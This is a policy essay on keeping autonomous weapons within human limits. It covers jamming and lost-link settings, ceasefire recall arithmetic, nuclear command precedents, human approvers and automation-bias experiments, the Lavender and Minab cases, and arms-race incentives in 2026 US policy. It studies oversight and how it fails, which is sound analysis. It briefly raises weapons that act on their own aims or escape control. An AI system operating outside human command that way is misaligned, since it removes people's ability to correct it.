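If jamming breaks the link on 70 of every 100 flights, weapons set to stop when they lose the link can complete at most 30 attacks, while weapons set to continue could complete all 100 if they navigate and recognise their targets well enough. A squadron gains more from the "continue" setting as the enemy spends more on jammers.

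In 2023, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and reported that Russia had roughly one major electronic-warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front. In 2025, they wrote that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one cause, along with bad weather, technical faults and inexperienced pilots.

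A government gives up little control when software steers only the last 500 metres of a drone's flight. At 100 kilometres an hour, that stretch takes about 18 seconds, and the government will rarely change its orders in that time. A drone that searches for an hour without a communication link leaves far more time for its orders to go out of date.

Jamming has also encouraged a solution that needs no autonomy. Since 2024, Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that trail a thin optical fibre, through which the pilot sees and steers. Jammers cannot break this link, but the fibre adds weight and can snag or snap, and many of the early ones were only 10 to 20 kilometres long. An army that accepts these drawbacks can often keep a person in control at short range. The case for weapons that keep operating after losing contact is stronger for targets farther away.

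Some weapons that keep operating without a communications link have crossed borders. Russia's Shahed-type drones fly to coordinates that a person chose before launch. In 2024 Ukrainian forces misled many of them with false satellite signals, and some strayed into Belarus, an ally of Russia. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. A Belarusian general said jamming had thrown the drones off course, while the Polish government called the incursion deliberate, and the flight paths alone are not enough to establish which account is correct.

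A machine's setting for lost links can matter very often in a war like the one in Ukraine. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites President Zelenskyy's figure of over 22,000 robotic missions at the front in three months. People may have controlled most of those machines remotely, but if one mission in 20 had lost its link, the setting would have determined what the machine did next about 1,100 times.

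In *Navigating the Minefield*, a US Army War College study, Bell (2025) accepts that autonomy is most attractive where communications fail. He would allow weapons only limited responses there, under strict conditions that people have programmed beforehand. He concludes, partly from the history of landmines, that autonomous weapons need reliable fail-safes and firm limits on time and area.

### A ceasefire with a hundred weapons in flight

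In a hypothetical case, an air force launches 50 drones an hour at targets two hours away, so it always has 100 in flight. At noon the government agrees to a ceasefire that takes effect immediately. The air force stops launching and recalls the 60 drones it can reach. Jamming has cut off the other 40, which attack between noon and two o'clock.

The number of attacks after the ceasefire is

launches per hour × hours of flight × share out of contact = 50 × 2 × 0.4 = 40.

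Shorter missions reduce the number of drones out of contact at any one time. If the drones take off half as far from their targets, only 50 are in flight at noon, and 20 of them are out of contact. But either the launch crews have to work closer to enemy artillery or the air force has to give up its more distant targets.

Ministers who expect the talks to end at noon could set an expiry time, so that every drone disarms itself at 12:30 unless it receives an extension. If the 40 drones out of contact would have arrived at an even rate over two hours, only 10 attack before the expiry time. If the talks fail, the other 30 disarm needlessly because the extension cannot reach them.

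The strictest option is to require confirmation, so that a drone needs a fresh order just before it attacks. The 40 drones out of contact would then not attack after noon. But if the war went on, only the 60 in contact could attack, and the enemy could lower that number by adding jammers.

| Setting | Attacks after the ceasefire | Share of drones that attack if the war goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Continue under last orders | 40 | 100% |
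| Flights half as long | 20 | 100% |
| Disarm at 12:30 unless extended | 10 | 70% |
| Flights half as long, and disarm at 12:30 unless extended | 10 | 80% |
| Fresh order before each attack | 0 | 60% |

With shorter flights, the same 10 drones attack after the ceasefire, but fewer disarm unnecessarily at the expiry time if the talks fail.

These figures assume that jamming cuts off drones at random, but it is usually heaviest near the targets. If the 40 drones out of contact are the 40 closest to their targets, they include all 25 due before 12:30, so the expiry time stops only 15. A fresh order just before each attack would never get through, which would make the drones useless even in wartime. The air force could send the order earlier, as each drone entered the jammed area, but by noon these 40 drones would already have received it and would all attack.

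Diplomats can reduce the problem without changing the drones by scheduling a ceasefire to begin some time after it is signed. Germany and the Allies signed the armistice of 1918 shortly after 5 a.m., but it took effect at 11, which gave the news time to reach the front. The historian Joseph Persico has estimated that more than 2,700 men died that day. With a two-hour delay, the 40 drones would still attack, but they would not break the agreement. The agreement could also require both sides to switch off their jammers, so that more drones could receive the recall. But an army that doubts the ceasefire will last may keep its jammers on for protection.

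A recall must also be hard to fake, or the enemy will send a false one. But if a weapon's checks are too strict, it will reject real recalls. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang for 29 years after the Second World War because he thought news of Japan's surrender was an enemy trick. He gave up in 1974 only when his former commander came to the island and relieved him of duty. A drone can check a digital signature in a fraction of a second, but jamming can still prevent the signed message from reaching it.

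### Always and never

Nuclear war planners have worked on this problem longer than anyone. In a 1992 book on American control of nuclear weapons, Feaver called it the "always/never" problem. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give a valid order, and never otherwise. Many safeguards against unauthorised use give a valid order one more way to fail. Requiring a code stops a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal one if an attack on the capital keeps the code from arriving.

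The requirement that nuclear weapons never detonate without authorization also covers accidents. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. An American weapons-safety engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

From the late 1950s, American bombers could take off on warning of an attack and fly towards the Soviet Union, but they had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. That coded order was a fresh order of the kind in the table, and requiring it put "never" first. A ballistic missile cannot turn back, so the decision to launch has to be right the first time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's declassified *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* reflects this difference. Under it, if a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, the commander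 was to warn crewed forces on their way to retaliate that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets.

### Eisenhower's written conditions

President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with the "always" half of the problem partly by giving authority in advance. The National Security Council (1956) stated in March of that year that the president would determine any advance authorisation to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower signed a general authorisation on 22 May 1957, and officials spent about three years turning it into detailed instructions. The early drafts covered attacks by sea or air on American territory when there was too little time to ask for approval, according to *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

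According to Burr (2001), who edited the Archive's publication of the instructions, only a few top commanders held the authority. They could use it only after the enemy had made a major attack, such as a nuclear strike on the United States or a "major assault" on large American forces abroad, and only if they had too little time or no means to reach higher authority. It was "effective only until it is possible ... to communicate with the President" or whoever was acting for him.

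Those conditions still left much to judgement, since a general had to decide whether an assault was "major". They also did not require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons. If Soviet-bloc troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without asking anyone.

Eisenhower tried to limit the danger by wording the instructions carefully and restricting who read them. He revised the drafts so that no one would assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation", and thought that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He expected only six or seven commanders to see the instructions, and he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet them and make sure they all understood the "letter and spirit" in the same way. A government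 can load the same text into thousands of drones, but it can't use a meeting like this to make sure they all apply it as intended.

Historians cannot fully judge how tight the conditions were, because censors have removed everything under the heading "Operational Limitations" from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the order for the bomber and missile force. The order does refer to an attack confirmed by procedures the president had approved, so a commander could not rely on a rumour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, documents suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions in force. Unnamed sources told the newspaper in 1998 that parts of the arrangement still existed, but no public document confirms this.

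### The locks of 1962

On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in Europe, to strengthen protection against unauthorised use. Members of Congress had visited bases there in 1960 and found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs, sometimes with a lone American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. A locked bomb would not work without a code held by higher headquarters, so it stayed unusable if communications failed before the code arrived.

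The Navy's missile submarines went without coded locks throughout the Cold War because a code might never have reached them. Instead, several members of the crew had to act together to launch a missile. The United States therefore relied most on its officers' discipline aboard these submarines, which it was least sure of reaching.

The locks on land-based missiles may have been ineffective at first, though this is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command kept the code for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code to enable a missile. If Blair was right, officers who cared more about ensuring that missiles could always launch when ordered had cancelled a political limit without removing the lock.

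A drone could carry a similar lock at little cost. The defence ministry could issue a digital key for each day's missions, and no drone would arm without it. This would stop a squadron from launching on its own initiative, but once a drone had accepted the key, the lock would not stop it from attacking after a ceasefire declared an hour later. A key that expires would help with both problems, because a drone could not arm or stay armed with an old key.

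### The submarine B-59

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The crews endured extreme temperatures and breakdowns (National Security Archive, 2012). On 27 October 1962, American ships found one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. Washington had issued a notice explaining this signal, but Soviet submarine commanders later said they had never received it. B-59 surfaced that night with its batteries exhausted. Logs from the American ships record the hunt and the surfacing.

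Nobody recorded what Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered. In the version the National Security Archive (2022) considers most likely, he climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade. Searchlights blinded them, and aircraft flew low overhead, firing cannon. Savitsky thought war had begun, so he called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment blocked the stairs down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

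Much of this comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. Three officers from B-59 also said that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, but none of them witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, and he spoke about it in public only once, in 1997. He said that a captain in that position could have dived and then come to believe he was at war, but he avoided saying what Savitsky had ordered. Peace News, a British campaigning magazine, interprets the three officers' accounts differently, placing the order earlier, while the submarine was still submerged. It also says that Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers. The evidence therefore does not fully support the popular story that Arkhipov cast a single vote against nuclear war.

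Every version has the same weakness, which is that a commander who loses contact may have to judge for himself whether the conditions for using his weapons have been met. Savitsky could use his weapons if war had begun, but he could not ask Moscow whether it had. Eisenhower's commanders might have faced a similar question, though they had procedures for confirming an attack and larger staffs to help them.

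A machine in Savitsky's place would not have panicked. But it would have detected explosions, cannon shells and aircraft 20 to 30 metres overhead, which together look very much like an attack, and it might have fired if its instructions allowed it to return fire. Arkhipov recognised these signs as a warning because he could guess what the Americans wanted. A machine would have no crew aboard to protect, so a government could simply forbid it to return fire.

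The submarine commanders also hid the incident from their own government. Their draft report to Moscow that winter left it out, and they tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The best-known accounts come from the American journalist David Hoffman and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command. According to them, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. A few officers in a deep bunker would then check whether the leaders had given permission in advance, whether all contact with the military command had failed, and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If all three conditions were met, the officers could launch rockets that would fly over the country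 and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

The evidence that Perimeter exists is strong. The Soviet Union tested the command rockets in flight, and in 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces said publicly that the system existed and was on duty. The role of the people in the bunker is less certain. Yarynich said that they made the final decision and that Soviet leaders had rejected a fully automatic version. Other writers say that the system could launch without them. Russia has published nothing that settles the question.

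Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely. Leaders who were sure their own forces would retaliate could wait to see whether a radar warning was real, instead of firing before the enemy's missiles arrived. The same reasoning applies to some autonomous weapons. A government that trusts its ships to defend themselves against missiles while out of contact has less reason to attack the enemy's launchers first.

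According to Yarynich, Perimeter's officers could act only if communications had failed and they had both permission and evidence of nuclear explosions. A drone that continues its mission when its link fails needs no such evidence, so an ordinary jammer is enough to leave it operating without human control.

### How far the precedent carries over

The great powers built their nuclear controls for small numbers of weapons under heavy guard. Soldiers keep attack drones in trenches and vans, and Ukrainian units often modify them in their own workshops. A defence ministry may order every drone to stop when it loses its link, but a unit that loses most of its drones to jamming has a motive and the means to change that setting.

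The number of missions also affects what leaders will accept. If one mission in 10,000 ended in an unauthorised attack, a force flying 22,000 missions in three months would have about two such attacks. No government would accept that rate for nuclear weapons, but many would accept it for small drones, whose warheads might kill a few people, especially if stricter settings would prevent hundreds of successful attacks. Even a small warhead, though, could cause serious political damage if the drone struck a neutral neighbour.

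Armies that use drones every day could track how often the link fails and what each drone does next, then adjust the expiry times, provided that enough drones leave records. Governments lack this kind of evidence about their nuclear controls, which they have had to judge from exercises, accidents and near misses because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Nuclear planners also had a reason to grant authority in advance that does not apply to most drone missions. Eisenhower's instructions and Perimeter both addressed the fear that a single attack might destroy a country's leaders or weapons before anyone could respond. A ship under missile attack faces a similar problem on a much smaller scale, because it may sink while its captain waits for permission. A squadron that fails to destroy a radar today can usually try again tomorrow. The delay may expose its pilots to danger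 for another day, but it rarely determines whether the country can defend itself.

One of Eisenhower's conditions was that his commanders' authority ended as soon as they could reach the president again. A similar condition would suit the drones in the invented case. A drone that regained its link could be required to ask for new orders before attacking, which would take a few seconds and a short radio transmission that the enemy might detect. This would not protect the neighbour while the drones were out of contact.

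## Whether human approval near the weapon preserves the limits

Many people who worry about autonomous weapons want a person near the weapon to approve each target. The approver acts for an authority too far away to look at every target itself. According to NDTV, the Pentagon says it already keeps a human in the loop for critical decisions, and its revised targeting doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output.

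In the invented case, the air force could put an officer in a crewed aircraft near the border, with a short-range link that the enemy can't easily jam. A drone that finds a radar would send the officer a picture and a position, then wait for an answer.

### What the approver needs

The officer first needs information about the limit as well as the target. A picture may show a radar clearly without showing that it is 12 kilometres from the border. To protect the foreign technicians at the site 30 kilometres away, the officer would also have to know that they are there and why the cabinet created the strip. Some of this information should come from outside the weapon, because if the officer's map takes its position from the drone's faulty navigation, the officer will repeat the drone's mistake.

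The officer also needs time to compare these facts, and enough training to know how the software tends to go wrong. Accurate data are not enough, because people can misread them, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they mistook a climbing airliner for a descending one. ARI adds that displays should show the basis for a recommendation and that commanders should expect approvers to question it.

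Finally, the officer must be free to refuse. If the squadron demands a written explanation for every refusal but none for an approval, an officer who refuses ten doubtful targets has to write ten explanations, and may also have to face the pilots whose route those radars cover. To avoid merely adding another agent who shares the squadron's aims, the cabinet could appoint approvers who report to the ministry and whose promotion doesn't depend on the squadron commander.

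In the monitoring model, an approver raises *m* to 1, because somebody looks at every attack. But *q*, the chance that looking reveals a breach, still depends on the approver's information, time, competence and freedom to refuse.

### Experiments on automation bias

People can have all of these and still accept a machine's output without adequate checks, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

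In the largest experiment on a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which each aircraft was partly hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at it.

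In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants read that the adviser either had finished extensive testing or was still undergoing it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants got no advice, for comparison.

In the researchers' statistical model, participants who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The evidence that more knowledge helps is thinner, because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the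 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly. The percentages also include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure influence more than error.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

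To measure bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

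Cadets also paid more attention to the description of the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Relying on the description is sensible if it is honest, but a manufacturer who exaggerates its tests could mislead trained officers more than civilians.

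The cadets were no better than civilians at using correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. Those figures are hard to interpret because, judging by the totals, they appear to include rounds in which people were right the first time and had no reason to switch.

Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment can't isolate its effect. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, knew more about AI and were better at recognising the aircraft during practice. They were also students earning a tiny amount of course credit, with no lives at stake.

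Automation bias was probably less likely in the test than it would be in war, for two reasons. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an approver usually sees the machine's proposal first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more such errors when a machine is consistently accurate. The test could not measure another kind of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine gives no warning.

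### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known allegation of hurried approval concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in its war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’* in +972 Magazine and on the Hebrew news site Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample of several hundred names that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

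The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early accounts of checks lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. But they also say Israel used Lavender to generate targeting recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the military's description of it as a database.

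Both sides agree that the system exists and that intelligence staff used it in their work on targets. No public record establishes how long the checks usually took, how often the system was wrong, or how many people died because of its errors.

If the officers rushed, more time or staff would have helped. If commanders had chosen to accept weak evidence, an approver could have followed the rules and still authorised many wrongful attacks. Only someone with authority over the commanders could have corrected that by demanding stronger evidence.

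The reported figures are still useful for working out what a fast approver can achieve. At *t* seconds per target, an approver decides on 3,600 ÷ *t* targets an hour. If a share *e* of the machine's nominations are wrong and the approver catches a share *c* of those, the number of wrong approvals an hour is

(3,600 ÷ *t*) × *e* × (1 − *c*).

An approver who spends 20 seconds on each nomination can review 180 an hour. If 10 per cent of the nominations are wrong, 18 of those will be wrong. Catching half of them would be difficult at that speed, and the approver would still approve nine wrong nominations an hour.

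Slowing down makes each approval more reliable only if the approver uses the extra time to catch more errors. At two minutes per target, the same approver, still catching half the errors, would decide on 30 targets an hour and wrongly approve 1.5. That is a sixth as many mistakes on a sixth as many targets, so the same share of approvals is wrong. Catching nine in ten errors would cut the 1.5 to 0.3.

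A second approver could cut the nine mistakes to 4.5, but only if the two approvers are likely to notice different things. If both look at the same screen and it is missing a fact, they may make the same mistake.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

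The Pentagon began an inquiry in March and said in October that it was continuing, but had not published its report by late that month. Most of what outsiders know about the findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg News.

The officials said the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Walls later separated it from the compound, and satellite pictures showed a playground and sports markings. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says an analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility.

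Staff also had little time. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said the order for such a large attack had left less time to finalise them. The military had also cut the number of people working to protect civilians.

Officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too much on AI. These staff expected Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes, to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

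No published evidence shows that AI chose the school. The Washington Post reported in March that the military was using Maven to generate and prioritise targets in Iran, but that doesn't establish how this site got on the target list. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the site, but also describes AI's role as unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but he was not part of the inquiry.

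The officials' account suggests a kind of automation bias that the cadet experiment couldn't measure, in which people miss a problem because the software doesn't flag it. This would be a human failure in the use of AI, and the old record could have caused the same strike without any AI. The inquiry's report might show whether anyone would have checked the site more carefully if Maven had not been available.

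A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. Its conclusion is not legally binding and doesn't depend on whether software proposed the target.

If the officials are right, the approvers needed the 2019 analyst's note much more than a few extra seconds. With only the database entry, they could have spent ten minutes reviewing the site and still approved it. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could automatically check sites against public maps and flag suspicious ones for a person to review.

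### A minimum of five seconds

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when necessary for a mission, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

ARI says that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that the picture keeps improving until about seven. One of its sources is *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, a 2017 laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

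Remembering where cars were is much easier than deciding whether a walled building is a barracks or a school. A driver can also see most of what matters by looking at the road, while the facts that mattered in Minab were in a separate database. The study therefore supports the claim that one or two seconds is too short, but gives little reason to think five is enough.

ARI's own argument also casts doubt on its five-second minimum. It says that an operator with ten seconds or less can't properly assess a recommendation and override it. ARI describes five seconds as the lower end of what might work and accepts that time alone does not guarantee real oversight.

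An approver who took exactly five seconds per target could decide on 720 targets an hour. If the error rate and the share of errors caught were the same as before, the approver would wrongly approve 36 targets an hour. The 20-second checks alleged in Gaza would have met the rule, since they were four times as long as its five-second minimum.

The proposal could still be useful, mainly because it would make human approval the legal default. A drone that had lost contact could not attack without a waiver, and members of Congress would learn when commanders issued one. They could then ask why a particular commander needed so many. But the people who most want to use the weapons would issue the waivers, and Congress might hear of a waiver only after the attack.

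Lawmakers could instead set a minimum share of errors that approvers must catch. Inspectors could slip false nominations into the queue during training, and occasionally during operations if no weapon could act on them. If an approver caught only 25 of 50, the force would have to slow the queue, improve the display or retrain the approver. Inspectors would also learn which kinds of mistakes approvers miss. The tests would work only if the false nominations resembled real errors, including old records that look normal.

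### Supervising the whole mission

Supporters of the chain of command reply that people have more control when they supervise a whole mission than when they approve each target in a hurry. The earlier example gives this some support. In an area with 4 radars and 400 similar objects, the software declared an average of 4 false targets. An approver who caught half of them would leave 2. Planners who shrank the area left only 0.4 without anyone reviewing individual targets, and adding the approver would reduce that to 0.2.

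A mission supervisor can also ask questions about the whole target list. An approver might spend an hour giving each of 180 targets 20 seconds. A supervisor could spend the same hour finding every site that nobody had checked against recent pictures and suspending attacks on those sites. If the accounts of Minab are accurate, suspending attacks on unchecked sites might have saved the school, provided the database recorded when somebody last examined each site.

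Supervisors can also track totals and stop a mission when individually acceptable strikes add up to more civilian deaths than the cabinet would tolerate. They can react to a pattern too, as the US Air Force did when it restricted Patriot batteries in 2003.

But supervisors can't notice something that appears only at the last moment, such as the church steeple that an American crew saw twelve seconds before impact in 1999. If they are watching a hundred drones at once, they may do little more than read reports of attacks that have already happened. No public trial has compared the two methods with the same number of staff and the same targets.

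A government can combine them by requiring individual approval only for the attacks it cares most about. In the invented case, a target might need approval from the officer in the aircraft only if it is within 40 kilometres of the border. If 10 of every 180 targets were that close, the officer would have six minutes for each instead of 20 seconds, long enough to call the ministry about a site where foreign technicians might be working.

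Somebody still has to decide which targets the officer sees. If the software forwards only targets it classifies with low confidence, the officer will never see those it misclassifies with high confidence. Distance from the border is a safer test, because staff can measure it on a map without relying on the software's classification. The officer could also review a random sample of the other 170, which would give the cabinet some idea of how many mistakes were being missed.

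## Whether political authorities will keep the limits they set

A weapon that stays within its limits can still do harm if the government that set them later drops them. Germany's leaders dropped their own limit on submarine attacks in February 1917, although it had helped to keep the United States out of the war. Governments that limit autonomous weapons face a similar temptation, because a limit makes their forces less effective and the enemy may not accept the same one.

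### Why rivals might loosen their limits

Suppose the government in the invented case orders that a person must approve every attack. Its drones have to wait for approval, and those out of contact cannot attack. If the enemy has no such rule, its drones strike sooner and keep working under jamming. The government can't see how the enemy has set its drones, so it may assume they attack without approval and drop its own rule. The enemy's government reasons the same way. Both sides end up with faster weapons that make more mistakes, and neither gains an advantage.

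The table gives invented values for how well the government does in each case. The enemy's values mirror them.

| | Enemy keeps its limits | Enemy drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its limits | 3 | 1 |
| Government drops its limits | 4 | 2 |

The government does better by dropping its limits, whether the enemy keeps its own (4 instead of 3) or drops them (2 instead of 1). The same is true for the enemy, so both drop their limits and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

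Some governments have moved to drop a limit they had accepted on land mines. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw from the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and they said the threat from Russia had grown.

American politicians and analysts apply the same reasoning to AI. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said any policy on military AI must consider what adversaries are doing, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine while the United States deliberates.

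### Horowitz's reply

Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official, worries less. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, since a drone that attacks the wrong object is wasted and may kill friendly troops, and officers cannot plan operations with unpredictable weapons.

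If that is right, the table leaves out the harm, *c*, that a less controlled weapon does to the side that uses it. Dropping the limits is then worth 4 − *c* or 2 − *c*, depending on what the enemy does. When *c* is greater than 1, the government does better by keeping its limits whatever the enemy does, and the dilemma disappears. Horowitz and the people who fear a race therefore disagree mainly about how large *c* is compared with the gain in speed.

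The Pentagon's refusal to field LOCAAS suggests that military leaders sometimes consider *c* large. But they have to estimate it before a war, and such estimates can be badly wrong, as when NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000.

More seriously, *c* includes only harm that the armed forces care about. The squadron commander in the invented case would call a drone reliable if it destroyed every radar it found, including the one 12 kilometres from the border. Armed forces may want weapons they can control without wanting the limits politicians have set. Horowitz does not rely on the military alone either, and told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force.

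If the competitive argument is right, governments will loosen limits when they think a rival is ahead, give the rival as their reason, and not wait for the software to become reliable. If Horowitz's argument is right, armed forces will keep testing, restrict weapons that fail, and hand over decisions only as reliability improves. Governments would buy more autonomous weapons in either case, so growth in spending would not show which argument is right.

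### The new American doctrine and the president's order

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 gives some support to the competitive argument. According to NDTV, it states that a person currently starts each action, and describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. One reason it gives is that adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

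That passage comes from a chapter about the future and approves no particular weapon. The doctrine also holds commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war whatever automated tools they use, and an appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a review lasting several years, so they are not simply a reaction to a rival's new drone. Still, officers will use this doctrine to write the next war plans, and it presents full autonomy as something they may need.

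President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June. In it, the White House says competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying military AI rapidly. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which is close to what Horowitz expects armed forces to want.

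The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost contact, so if the Pentagon applied the definition strictly, it could not use the drones in the invented case without a working link. If it instead counted a timer or a stored border line as corrective action, the definition would rule out very little.

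NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to respect the chain of command, which it defines as the line of properly designated people who exercise authority to achieve "a lawful objective". This requirement would exclude a weapon that pursued its own aims or took instructions from its manufacturer. It does not restrict what the people in the chain may order, and the public text does not require a person to approve an attack. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, which may contain further rules.

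NSPM-11 removed an earlier limit when it cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its guidance. The guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to take people out of decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Other American policy still keeps people in those decisions, but the public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent ban.

### The missing directive

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. In mid-August *DoW Directives*, the Department of War's official list, still showed the January 2023 version. By early December the Pentagon had apparently published no replacement, so the public cannot know what the revision will change or whether officials have finished it.

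The delay may mean that officials want to drop more than their lawyers will accept, or that they are taking the time critics asked for. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks. He asked how the new version would keep autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and whether adversaries might exploit such incidents to weaken the United States' access to bases abroad. He had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS about a week later.

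A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive has never required that, since it lets officials approve weapons that attack without further human intervention. People who believe the official may expect the revision to keep a safeguard that the current version lacks.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

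On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team's leaders plan to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027.

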